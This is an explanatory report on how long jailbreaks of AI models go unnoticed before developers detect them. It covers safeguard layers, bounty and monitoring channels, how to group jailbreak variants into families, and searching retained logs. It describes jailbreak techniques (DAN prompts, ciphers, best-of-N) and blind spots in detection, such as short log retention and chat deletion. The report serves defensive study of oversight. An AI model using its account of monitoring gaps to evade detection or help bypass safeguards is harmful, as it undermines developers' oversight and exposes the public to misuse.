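# Estimating how long a jailbreak was exploited before a developer detected it

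## What the detection lag measures and how developers notice jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for things like weapon designs or malicious software, but people keep finding wordings that work anyway. A developer can usually block a jailbreak after learning of it, and by then somebody may have been using it for an hour or for most of a year. The detection lag is the time between the first use and the developer's noticing. It is hard to estimate mainly because nobody records the first use. Developers and testers have published figures for how long jailbreaks take to find and to fix, but apparently none for how long people use them before the developer notices.

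### Jailbreaks and the safeguards they get past

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing by the Center for a New American Security, describes a jailbreak as a forbidden request (the payload) wrapped in additional content that tricks the system into answering (the exploit). The two are separable, so anyone with a good exploit can attach a new payload to it every day. A jailbreak is universal when the same exploit works across most harmful requests in a domain. The "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days was universal in a very broad sense, since it worked with almost any request. Other jailbreaks work for only one request or a handful.

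*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes "minor" jailbreaks, which get past a block, but only for requests that Anthropic was refusing out of extra caution. Detection lags for minor jailbreaks may be a poor guide to lags for universal ones, because different people look for each kind and have different reasons to keep quiet.

Developers use several kinds of safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Real-time classifiers are separate AI systems that check the prompt and the answer during the conversation and stop it if either looks dangerous. Anthropic found that its first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. An offline monitor is a classifier that runs on stored conversations after the model has answered. It can't stop that answer, but because no user is waiting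 for it, the developer can use a slower and more capable system.

For detection, when a check runs matters more than how strong it is. A successful jailbreak has, by definition, got past the refusal training and any real-time classifier, which let it through as an ordinary conversation without raising an alarm. To find it in the traffic, someone has to review that traffic again.

### The timeline from discovery to fix

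| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone works out an exploit, perhaps on a different model |
| First successful use | The exploit first gets blocked help out of the deployed model in question |
| First harmful use | Someone first uses it to do harm, as opposed to testing it |
| Sharing | The finder passes it on privately or sells it |
| Public posting | It appears where anyone can read it |
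| Report | Someone sends it to the developer |
| Detection | The developer recognises that this specific jailbreak works |
| Fix | The developer deploys a change that stops it |

The detection lag runs from first successful use to detection, whoever found the jailbreak. Exposure runs on to the fix:

exposure = detection lag + time to deploy a fix

"First use" here means the earliest success by any prompt in the jailbreak's family. A family is a set of prompts that an analyst treats as versions of one jailbreak under a stated rule, and people can reasonably disagree about what that rule should be.

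The detection lag is measured from the first successful jailbreak rather than the first harm, mostly because logs record prompts and answers, while intent has to be guessed. That first success can come from a curious researcher who means no harm. The lag is therefore an upper limit on how long harmful use went unnoticed, and the true period of harm may be much shorter or may not exist.

In real cases, some events may not happen, or they may happen in a different order. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bounty operator 0DIN worked on Claude Fable 5 on its first day. These jailbreaks were discovered before the model was released, and so before anyone could use them on it.

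The later dates are hard to pin down for the jailbreak that did make headlines. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards, and word of this reached the US government. On Friday, June 12, at 5:21pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an order restricting foreign access, and it suspended the model for everyone. The date of first use isn't public, but the model had been available for less than four days, so nobody could have exploited the jailbreak for longer than that.

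On a strict reading, Anthropic detected the jailbreak some time after June 12. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order came without specific details of the concern, and CNAS quoted the company describing the evidence it had as merely "verbal". Anthropic then spent about two weeks reviewing the Amazon report with the government and others. It classed the technique as minor, trained a classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases, and brought the model back on July 1. On this reading, exposure lasted up to three weeks, but the public could not reach the model for most of that time. It makes more sense to stop counting when access stops, because taking a model offline ends exposure as surely as a fix does.

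Fix dates can also be unreliable. *Anthropic* (iGuRu.gr, 2026), a Greek news item, reports a security researcher's complaint that exactly the same prompts worked on Claude after Anthropic had marked the jailbreak "resolved". This is one person's account, reported secondhand. If it is accurate, the hole either never closed or reopened, and the length of exposure depends on which happened.

### Time to find and time to repair

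The most widely quoted durations in this field are the hours that authorized red-teamers need to break a model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got through all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the mean was 50 hours.

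*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives comparable times from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The team took about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and over seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. It had jailbroken every model it had tried. In April 2026 the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimates the difficulty in dollars instead. The cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold, and the group found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest below an estimated $14,000.

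All of these measure what an attacker puts in before the first success. The lag starts at about that point and runs in calendar time, not hours of work. If, hypothetically, a jailbreak took 50 hours of skilled effort, one determined person could have it within a week of a model's release. The lag could then last a day or a year, depending on what that person does next.

A jailbreak that is harder to find might even have a longer detection lag, because fewer people could find and report it. Anthropic was more optimistic in 2025. It judged that a privately held universal jailbreak was unlikely to give an attacker lasting help, because the attacker would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters, red teams and public posters did. That argument is about the lag, which the 33 hours do not measure. By its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had also argued that many jailbreaks exploit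 overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known one may block others that nobody has noticed. Exposure would then end without detection, and nobody would have a record of the case.

Repair time starts at detection. In 2025 Anthropic expected simple adjustments to take 1–10 days, and weeks or months if an attack required a new kind of defence. Building a new classifier took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, but deploying it to production could add days. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the jailbreaks it had learned of privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped".

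Developers can tell from their own records when a repair started and finished, which may be why they publish repair times. But repair time can be the smaller part of the total exposure. For example, if a jailbreak was exploited for 90 days before detection and took two days to repair, the exposure would be 92 days, and halving the repair time would reduce it to 91.

### How a developer finds out

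Offline monitoring is the only channel that starts from the conversations themselves, so only it has a good chance of catching someone who tells nobody and otherwise behaves like any other customer. It tends to miss jailbreaks unlike those it was trained on. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of real user conversations collected over 10 months, detectors trained at a single point in time eventually failed as the prompts changed. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless conversations. Retraining works because universal jailbreaks evolve slowly. Detecting a really new one required an additional method.

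A monitor also misses traffic that never reaches it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, a setting on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers switched off both the blocking classifiers and the recording of flagged traffic. Anyone looking for suspicious exchanges had to go back to the raw transcripts.

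A developer may also choose to put less effort into detection. In 2025 Anthropic presented offline monitoring as a way to spot jailbreaks in actual use. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring for biological and chemical threats, having found it not "actionable enough" to prioritise. At least at that point, the company relied mostly on people reporting jailbreaks in this area or discussing them where others could see. Anthropic's summer 2026 account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, however, again lists offline monitoring as a layer.

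Bounty programmes pay people who find jailbreaks to report them. Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and has averaged more than 100 active participants a month. Participants work on a separate copy of the service with eight set biological questions, so a successful entry proves that a jailbreak works but doesn't show whether a customer had already found it. Bounties miss people who would rather use or sell a jailbreak than report it, people who refuse the secrecy agreement, and any jailbreaks the rules exclude. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions and received only an automated reply,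 so an outsider can't tell whether the report led to detection.

Threat intelligence means monitoring the places where attackers talk. For example, ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) draws on open sources, social media and covert contact with criminals, and some of this material is impossible to verify. Such monitoring finds jailbreaks in circulation but tends to miss those that stay with one person or a closed group. Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic's vendors found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces, but Anthropic acknowledged that it could not tell whether there were none or the vendors had failed to get access to the relevant spaces. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and such training is unlikely to appear on a forum.

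Developers also investigate their users. Anthropic's September report (2026) covers cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, grouped by actor. Such an investigation can reveal a jailbreak that someone is using for harm, but presumably only when something else about the account has drawn attention.

Developers can easily read public posts about jailbreaks, but these posts overrepresent people who want an audience and targets that are easy to break. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content, which helps explain why a model can look secure in its developer's documents and easy to jailbreak on social media. A public post also doesn't guarantee detection, because the developer may dismiss the claim. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak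 shortly after the model's launch and that the company replied that it was not a real one. If a developer wrongly dismisses a claim, the lag keeps growing, and the case may be left out of the data.

Warnings from governments and partners can reach several companies at once. CERT/CC, the coordination centre for software vulnerabilities at Carnegie Mellon University, issued one in April 2025, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. Such warnings usually start with professional testers, so, like bounty reports, they show which jailbreaks are possible but tend to miss what ordinary users have been doing. They can also contain too little detail to act on, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

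### Why the length of the lag matters

Anthropic's main worry about biological weapons is a non-expert who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. A detection lag of three months leaves ample time for such a project, but a lag of one afternoon does not. Anthropic is not certain that the work would take that long. A single long session might yield a usable plan, in which case even a short lag is dangerous. Anthropic's estimate of how often a strong public jailbreak is available also depends partly on how fast it notices one.

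The lag also determines which old conversations need review. When Anthropic discovered the gap on its contractor platforms, it knew the gap had opened in May 2025, so it could search the whole period. It ran a model over every human message in about 133 million exchanges, which flagged 1,197 transcripts. After it excluded its own teams' work and deliberate red-teaming, 62 remained, and staff read them all without finding clearly concerning misuse. Unlike that gap, which came from a wrong setting, a jailbreak has no known start date. A reviewer who guesses too late a date will miss the earliest users, possibly including the person who worked out the exploit and had the most time to use it.

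The Next Web reports a second incident on the same platforms, also not a jailbreak, in which contractors exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. Anthropic reportedly contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the flaw had been open to exploitation for several weeks.

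## What counts as the first use of a jailbreak that keeps changing

To estimate when a jailbreak was first used, a developer has to decide which earlier prompts contained the same jailbreak. People constantly edit jailbreaks, so the prompt a developer catches may be a late version of a much older one.

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model on day 0 and detects a jailbreak on day 25. The jailbreak's exact text first appears in the logs on day 20, but a different version had already worked on day 12. The technique behind both had worked on the developer's previous model on day −90.

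| Rule for sameness | Earliest match | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Day 20 | 5 days |
| Edited template | Day 12 | 13 days |
| Shared technique, on any model | Day −90 | 115 days |
| Shared weakness in the safeguard | Day −90 or earlier | At least 115 days |

The events are the same in every row, but the lag grows because each rule includes more prompts than the one above it, and adding prompts to a family can make its earliest date earlier but never later. A rule that wrongly splits a family may therefore make the lag too short by cutting off the earliest members, while one that wrongly merges two families may make it too long, even if only one early prompt is matched by mistake.

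The figure of 115 days also runs two models together, since the new one had been out for only 25.

### Separating the exploit from the payload

Matching identical text finds little if the analyst compares whole prompts, because the payload, meaning the harmful request, changes from one prompt to the next. The analyst has to separate the exploit from the payload and compare only the exploits. *JailbreaksOverTime* separated the two by asking a language model for a copy of the prompt with the harmful request replaced by a placeholder, and a copy of the request itself in case one of the answers was wrong. This worked 95% of the time. It tended to fail when part of the prompt was nonsense, as is often the case in jailbreaks found by automated search.

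A cipher rewrites the payload, so two uses of a jailbreak that relies on one can have very little text in common. The attacker reuses a procedure, which a text search won't necessarily find. Of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), most of them from experienced red-teamers, 19 used ciphers.

Even "identical" needs a definition, though an easy one. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious add-ons for AI agents, began with 8,414 records. Removing exact copies left 7,562, and also removing copies that differed only in formatting left 7,539. Ignoring formatting probably merges very few records that should stay separate.

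The rule's main weakness is that it fails whenever the exploit is edited. If an attacker uses software to reword the exploit before every request, no text appears twice, so whichever version the developer catches will seem to have been first used that day. The estimated lag will be near zero even if the attacker has been using the exploit for months.

### Grouping by similarity

An analyst who wants to catch edited versions can score how alike two texts are and put them in one family if the score passes a threshold. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, did this with attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to talk a language model into opening other players' bank accounts. (These are prompt injections, which override a model's instructions, rather than jailbreaks, but the grouping problem is the same.) They broke each text into overlapping strings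 of five characters and measured the overlap:

similarity = strings that both texts contain ÷ strings that either text contains

Each text, taken in order of appearance, joined the family of the most similar earlier "founder" if their similarity score was at least 0.6. Otherwise, it became the founder of a new family. This grouped 271,378 distinct texts into 121,226 families.

A research assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study then checked some pairs. All 130 pairs from within families read as edited copies, and 98% used the same technique, so there were few wrong merges. The assistant also checked 30 pairs that a threshold of 0.6 had split but 0.5 would have joined. All 30 read as edited copies too, so 0.6 was splitting families that most people would keep together. But only 73% of those pairs used the same technique. An edit can evidently change how an attack works while leaving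 most of its wording alone, so the rules in the table don't nest perfectly.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, grouped 1,405 jailbreak prompts from public sources by the number of edits needed to turn one into another. They linked prompts with a similarity above 0.5, then used an algorithm to find tightly linked clusters, which gave 131 groups. Three other algorithms gave between 127 and 140. The similar counts are reassuring about the number of groups, but dating a jailbreak's first use depends on the earliest prompt in its group, which could change even if the number of groups didn't.

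The group around the original "Do Anything Now" prompt shows what is at stake. Its first prompt appeared on January 8, 2023, and variants began to reach other forums on February 9. Anyone who searched only for the exact text of one of those variants would have put the start at least 32 days too late. (These are dates of posts, and the first use may have been earlier.)

If prompts are linked by resemblance, a long chain may reach back to an unrelated prompt, because A can resemble B and B can resemble C while A and C have almost nothing in common. Comparing every prompt with a founder prevents such chains. However, a jailbreak that people edit often enough will stop resembling its founder, and its latest version will then look like a new jailbreak with a recent start date.

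### Shared techniques and shared weaknesses

Grouping by technique requires describing what each prompt does. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used GPT-4 to list the tactics in 16,854 prompts from real chats. It then grouped the tactics by embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, with a similarity threshold of 0.75. It compared the tactics' definitions because tactics with very different names could have the same definition. This reduced 105,438 tactics to 5,688 clusters.

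The average prompt contained about six tactics, which makes its first use hard to date. A prompt with six tactics belongs to six families, each with its own first date, and if one of the tactics is role-play, that family's date may go back to the early days of ChatGPT. If the analyst instead requires the whole combination to match, a user who drops one unnecessary tactic appears to have invented a new jailbreak. Comparing embeddings of whole prompts can also pull in innocent text. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts had embeddings close to those of ordinary prompts for role-playing games.

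Another option is to define a family by what a single fix would block. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, trained a classifier on one example from each of several jailbreak strategies, plus machine-written imitations. Attacks using the same strategies then succeeded less than 1/240 as often. Unseen variants, such as the same strategy with a different cipher, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. So a fix can also block attacks quite different from the examples it was built from, though less reliably. But this definition depends on how good the fix is, so a developer who built a better one would have to report a longer lag.

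The broadest rule groups all jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness in the safeguard. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) looked for such groups by measuring how each jailbreak changed the model's internal activity. Jailbreaks of the same type clustered together, roughly as a person would have sorted them by meaning, but the paper cautions that similar meaning need not imply a similar underlying process. This rule could also define the weakness so broadly that it never goes away. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) argues that particular jailbreaks fade as vendors update their models, while the general vulnerability of safety training to hostile input persists. The "first use" of that vulnerability would be about as old as safety training, so it wouldn't help anyone decide which logs to read.

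### Testing what the exploit does

An analyst can test whether an old exploit works instead of comparing wording. *JailbreaksOverTime* combined each extracted exploit with 10 known harmful requests, each asking for a different type of harm, and counted the types that appeared in the answers. It classified the exploit as a jailbreak if five or more types appeared. Counting types matters because a model sometimes ignores the substituted requests and answers the original one each time, which produces ten harmful answers of the same type.

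The test misses jailbreaks that fit only one request, weak ones, and prompts so long that the test model has no room left to answer. It can also wrongly pass a harmful request that contains no jailbreak, if the test model answers such requests anyway. The test model was Mistral, a small open model, so a pass doesn't prove that the jailbreak worked on the developer's deployed model.

Bounty operators and developers also score how broadly a jailbreak applies. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* includes "retargetability", the share of tested subjects on which a jailbreak works. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks counts how many distinct tasks the same technique unlocks.

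The functional test is far too broad to define when two jailbreaks are the same, though, because two unrelated jailbreaks can both get a model to comply with all ten requests. It makes more sense to use similarity to find candidates, then use the test to check which of them worked on the model in question.

### What counts as success

A refused attempt doesn't count as the first use, though it may show that somebody was working on the exploit. A single refusal is weak evidence that the exploit didn't work, because models' answers are partly random. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this randomness alone flipped a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts. If the developer replays a refused prompt and it works, the weakness was probably already there when the prompt was refused, even though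 the user got nothing from it.

Partial answers make the first use harder to identify. Shen and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it answered the question, so describing what a botnet is, without explaining how to build one, was a failure. 0DIN's bounty requires a score of at least 70% on its tests for drugs and weapons, and 80% for copyrighted text. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated judges with different definitions of success, and some did noticeably worse on ambiguous answers that weren't refusals. In the invented example, suppose the edited version got only a vague answer on day 12 and a full one on day 15. The lag is then 13 days if the vague answer counts as a success and 10 if it doesn't.

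Human readers can also count failed attacks as successes. Tensor Trust scored an attack as successful only if the model's whole reply was "access granted". An attack failed if the reply began with those words and then continued, but the research assistant judged that 69% of such replies granted access and another 29% partly granted it.

A lenient judge is especially harmful here because one false success at an early date is enough to move the estimated start earlier. Chang and colleagues used an automated judge to estimate that their jailbreak prompts had an average success rate of 53%, then revised it to 28% after checking a sample by hand.

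A jailbreak found by accident still counts as a use if it gets blocked help out of the model. A novelist's elaborate role-play that does this counts, whatever the novelist wanted. The same role-play with a harmless question doesn't count, because the model gave no blocked help, even if the exploit would have worked with a harmful one. Some harmful answers involve no exploit at all. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which sorted conversations from a red-teaming challenge, needed a "No Technique" category for participants who had succeeded simply by asking. Those are failures of the safeguard, but they involve no jailbreak whose first use could be dated.

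### Reinvention and automated searches

Two people may come up with the same jailbreak independently. Chen and colleagues could partly tell copying from reinvention because the game recorded every attack that a player received. In 23.2% of successful hijacks, meaning attacks that got the model to grant access directly, the attacker had received the text before first using it. Other players used a text that someone else had used earlier, but the game had no record of them receiving it or anything similar. These players may have reinvented the text or found it outside the game.

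A developer usually can't tell whether the second inventor had heard of the first one's idea, because chat logs don't record what users read elsewhere. This doesn't matter for measuring the lag, since the model was vulnerable to the first inventor either way, but it does matter for tracing how the jailbreak spread.

An automated search may send thousands of variants in an afternoon. The first one that works is the first use, and the rest shouldn't count as thousands of separate jailbreaks with separate lags. The methodology paper *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) has a correction that an analyst could borrow. It lists the components of each variant, ignores those common to all of them, and measures how far each pair overlaps, from 0 to 1. If all the variants have equal weight, the formula comes to:

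effective number = (number of variants)² ÷ (sum of the full table of overlaps)

The table compares each variant with every variant, including itself. Four identical variants give 16 ÷ 16 = 1, and four with nothing in common give 16 ÷ 4 = 4. If each pair of different variants overlaps by half, the result is 16 ÷ 10 = 1.6.

### When the model changes

An exploit that worked on an old model may not work on its successor. Chang and colleagues trained 150 small models, some differing only in random details of their training. When a prompt worked at least nine times in ten on one model, it also worked that often 75.0% of the time on another model given the same safety training examples in a different order. When the researchers had also rerun the initial training on the same data, this fell to 60.9%. Commercial models are far larger, so the figures may not carry over, but successive releases also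 differ by much more than random details.

Hall reports that 130 jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 worked on Opus 4.8, while 0DIN found 11 on Fable 5 before access ended. A jailbreak's success on an older model is therefore a reason to search the new model's logs from the first day, but it doesn't count as the first use on the new model.

A small edit can also make a jailbreak work again after an update has blocked it. Shen and colleagues tested the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5. For the major groups, the average success rate was 69% on the March 2023 version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version. The best prompt still worked 48% of the time in November, and rewording raised that to as much as 86%. Under the edited-template rule, a jailbreak that is blocked and then works again after an edit is one family with an interruption.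 The developer should count the two periods separately and leave out the time when nothing worked. The "version" also has to include any classifiers around the model, because a developer can change those without changing the model.

### Whether there is a fact to find

"First use" has no definite date until the analyst has fixed the model version, the success criterion and a rule for which prompts count as the same jailbreak. A published lag of 13 days therefore depends on those choices. Once they are fixed, some prompt was the earliest to qualify, and it has a date even if the developer has deleted the log.

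A rule for dating a jailbreak's first use can be definite and still give the wrong date. For each jailbreak on an archived website, *JailbreaksOverTime* used the day when the jailbreak had the most net votes as its first day and ignored everything earlier. That is reasonable for simulating how jailbreaks spread, but it dates first use too late, since people had presumably been using the jailbreak while it was becoming popular.

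A more serious worry is that a developer could choose the rule after seeing the dates. In the invented example, switching to a rule that counts only identical text cuts the lag from 13 days to 5. Committing to a rule before the search would help, and so would publishing the lag under several rules. Readers could then see that the lag ranges from 5 to 115 days depending on the rule, and that any lag above 25 days must include time on an older model.

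If the developer can report only one number, 13 days is probably the best choice, because people often reword a jailbreak without changing what it exploits, and a success on the previous model did not expose this one. The technique rule, applied to the new model's logs from day 0, is better for finding the people who used the jailbreak. It will turn up many irrelevant conversations, but reading them is better than missing the earliest user.

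## Searching retained logs for earlier uses

A developer that has just detected a jailbreak can search its stored conversations for earlier uses. The first use happened no later than the earliest one the developer confirms, which gives a minimum for the detection lag. The true lag may be much longer, because the search misses some uses and developers delete old logs. For businesses using the strongest models, the developer may keep only 30 days of conversations, or none.

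### The search, step by step

There seems to be no standard procedure for such a search. A reasonable one would have eight steps:

1. Stop deleting old logs, as far as the privacy terms allow. Logs expire every day, so a developer that spends ten days preparing may lose the ten oldest days of conversations.
2. Build a signature, which describes whatever people would keep when they reuse the jailbreak, such as its wording, its structure or the way it disguises a request. Leave out the payload.
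3. Generate variants. A language model can reword the exploit, translate it and attach different payloads. Some variants should be simpler than the version the developer caught, because the earliest users may have had only a rough one.
4. Search in several ways and pool the results. A text search finds copies cheaply. An embedding search finds conversations with a similar meaning. A classifier trained on the variants may find less obvious relatives, but it has to read every conversation. The search should cover answers as well as prompts, since a cipher can make a prompt unrecognisable while the answer is in plain language.
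5. Confirm that the model complied. The stored answer is the best evidence. If only the prompt survives, the developer can replay it on the same version of the model and its classifiers, but a replay shows only what could have happened.
6. Group the confirmed hits by account, and mark the accounts of the developer's own testers. Otherwise the earliest hit may turn out to be the test that led to the detection.
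7. Read back through the history of each remaining account, including its failed attempts.
8. Date the earliest confirmed hit, and report the date together with the model version and the day the logs begin.

In the hypothetical case of a jailbreak detected on day 25, a text search alone would have found uses only as far back as day 20. To find the edited version from day 12, the developer needs an embedding search, a classifier or someone to read through an account's history.

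Accounts do not always correspond to individual people, because a person can open several and a business customer's account may carry requests from thousands of its own users. If the earliest prompt came through a business account, the developer may need the customer's help to find out who sent it.

### Uses the search misses

Recall, r, is the share of real uses that the search finds. Suppose people use the jailbreak at random times, at an average rate of λ a day, and the search has the same chance r of finding each use. It will miss (1 − r) ÷ r uses on average before the first one it finds, and the average gap between uses is 1 ÷ λ days. Multiplying these gives the average time from the true first use to the earliest hit:

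average delay = (1 − r) ÷ (r × λ)

For example, if the jailbreak was used once every two days (λ = 0.5) and the search has a recall of 0.4, the search misses an average of 1.5 uses before its earliest hit. That hit therefore comes, on average, three days after the first use.

The error in any one search may be quite different. In this example, 40% of searches find the true first use and have no delay. The rest are late by an average of five days. About one search in 20 is more than 12 days late.

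The average delay also depends heavily on how often people use the jailbreak:

| Rate of use | Recall 0.9 | Recall 0.4 | Recall 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a day | 16 minutes | 4 hours | 22 hours |
| One every 2 days | 5 hours | 3 days | 18 days |
| One every 30 days | 3 days | 45 days | 270 days |

Poor recall hardly affects the estimated start date for a popular jailbreak, because the search will probably still find some of its many early uses. But if one patient person uses a jailbreak once a month, missing the first few uses makes the estimate months too late, and that may be the person the developer most wants to find.

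The formula is probably too optimistic. The earliest versions of a jailbreak are likely to differ most from the version the developer caught, so recall may be lowest for the uses that matter most. One person's prompts also tend to share wording, so a search may find all of them or none. If the jailbreak spread from one user to many, the early uses were further apart in time than the later ones. The spacing of the hits can still help estimate an earlier start, but only with a method that accounts for this growth.

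Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the uses the search missed. A developer can plant known examples in the logs and count how many the search finds, but this only tests the search on examples somebody has already thought of.

A period without hits can also mean that some logs are missing. In November 2025, OpenAI reorganised part of its service and set one variable wrongly, after which the system silently dropped some audit log events. A second fault disrupted the monitoring that should have caught this, and OpenAI opened an incident only on February 19, 2026, after customers reported the problem. Audit logs record account activity rather than prompts, but conversation logs could fail in the same way. Before concluding that a week without hits had no jailbreaks, a developer should check that the logs for that week contain roughly the usual number of conversations.

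### False hits

If a developer searches 100 million conversations with a tool that wrongly flags one innocent conversation in a million, it will get about 100 false hits. With steady traffic over 30 days, the false hits will be about seven hours apart on average, and the earliest will probably fall on the first day of the logs. A developer that took the earliest hit as the first use would therefore date every jailbreak to around the day its logs begin.

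It's unrealistic to expect a detector accurate enough to search 100 million conversations without false hits. To keep the chance of even one false hit to 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one conversation in two billion. The retrained detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* has a 0.1% false alarm rate, which would produce 100,000 false hits in this search.

A reviewer has to confirm the hits by reading the answers or replaying the prompts. Going in date order and stopping at the first real use saves work. If that use came on day 20 of the 30, the reviewer must first reject about 67 false hits. A reviewer who wrongly accepts 1% of false hits has about an even chance of accepting at least one of the 67, which would make the estimated start too early. If a colleague with the same error rate independently checks whatever the reviewer accepts, the chance of this error falls below 1%.

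A loose search followed by strict checking suits this task, because reviewers can discard false hits but can't recover uses that the search never returned. Loosening the search raises recall but also brings in more false hits. This gives reviewers more to read and reduces other customers' privacy, since reviewers will see more of their innocent conversations.

### What developers have published about such searches

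No developer appears to have published a full account of searching its logs for earlier uses of a jailbreak. The closest example is Anthropic's response to the hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic checked the hacker's examples, then made a "wider review of recent usage" and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

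SecurityWeek's report is weak evidence about the lag between first use and detection because it gives no method, search period or error rate, and Fable 5 had been out for only a few days. The test of "genuinely dangerous" content would also leave out successful but minor jailbreaks.

When Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards that same week, Anthropic was in a good position to look for people who had used the technique earlier, because the model was so new that even a 30-day log would have covered all the time since its release. Anthropic lists "retroactively analyzing patterns of misuse" among the model's safeguards, but it doesn't mention such a search in its account of the episode.

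Searching the logs for earlier uses would have been difficult. Anthropic described the technique as essentially a request to find and fix flaws in a particular codebase, which defenders also ask for every day. The classifier it later trained to block the technique also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. If Anthropic ran it over old logs, it might find nearly every use, but it would also flag a lot of ordinary programming. Checking by hand would help less than usual because a reviewer might not be able to tell the jailbreak from honest work.

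A developer may be able to search even very large logs. Anthropic searched about 133 million exchanges in its review of the contractor platforms, though it was looking for dangerous content in general rather than one jailbreak.

### How far back the logs go

Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was a change only for organisations with zero data retention, meaning Anthropic didn't store their conversations. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations.

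Anthropic's stated reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. It cited best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. It also mentioned espionage and data extortion campaigns. Three days later, in its statement on the suspension of the two models, Anthropic said that the rule "allows us to research and mitigate jailbreaks".

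A best-of-N attack should be fairly easy to date afterwards, because the same account's log contains all the failed attempts around the successful one. Thirty days of logs are less helpful for a jailbreak that someone uses quietly for months. For the first month after a model's release, the logs cover all the time since its release. After that, each new day of logs replaces the oldest one. Fable 5.1 came out 83 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came out 70 days after that, according to the dates in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the rule. So 30 days of logs cover less than half the time that either Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 was the newest Fable model.

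If the jailbreak was already in use when the logs begin, the developer knows only that the lag is at least 30 days. Statistical methods for censored data can still use such a case, but the developer first has to recognise it. With one use every two days and a recall of 0.4, the search returns a hit about every five days. Even if people had been using the jailbreak all along, the first hit might easily fall on day 4 of the logs. The chance of no hits in the first 15 days would be about 5%, so the developer needs roughly 15 days without a hit before it can be fairly confident that the use began after the start of the logs.

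According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer products, the company may keep conversations for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as violations, and their classification scores for up to seven. Anthropic has the same limits for commercial customers. But a successful jailbreak often raises no flag, so Anthropic may delete that conversation on the normal schedule while keeping failed attempts that were flagged. These can still show that an account was testing the safeguards long before the 30-day window.

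Consumers can also delete their chats, and Anthropic removes deleted chats from its storage systems within 30 days. A careful attacker can therefore shorten the record of earlier uses by deleting the chats that contain them.

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic announced a system for businesses that could not accept the 30-day rule. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes logs that stay in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. If somebody used a jailbreak under that interim arrangement, Anthropic probably has no log of the conversation to search.

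*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now use the customer-held option, which keeps prompts and responses on their own servers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the system was in public beta. Its alerts contain neither prompts nor responses, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the conversations. The default minimum retention period remained 30 days, including for Fable 5.2. Eligible customers could still get interim zero retention for their own internal applications.

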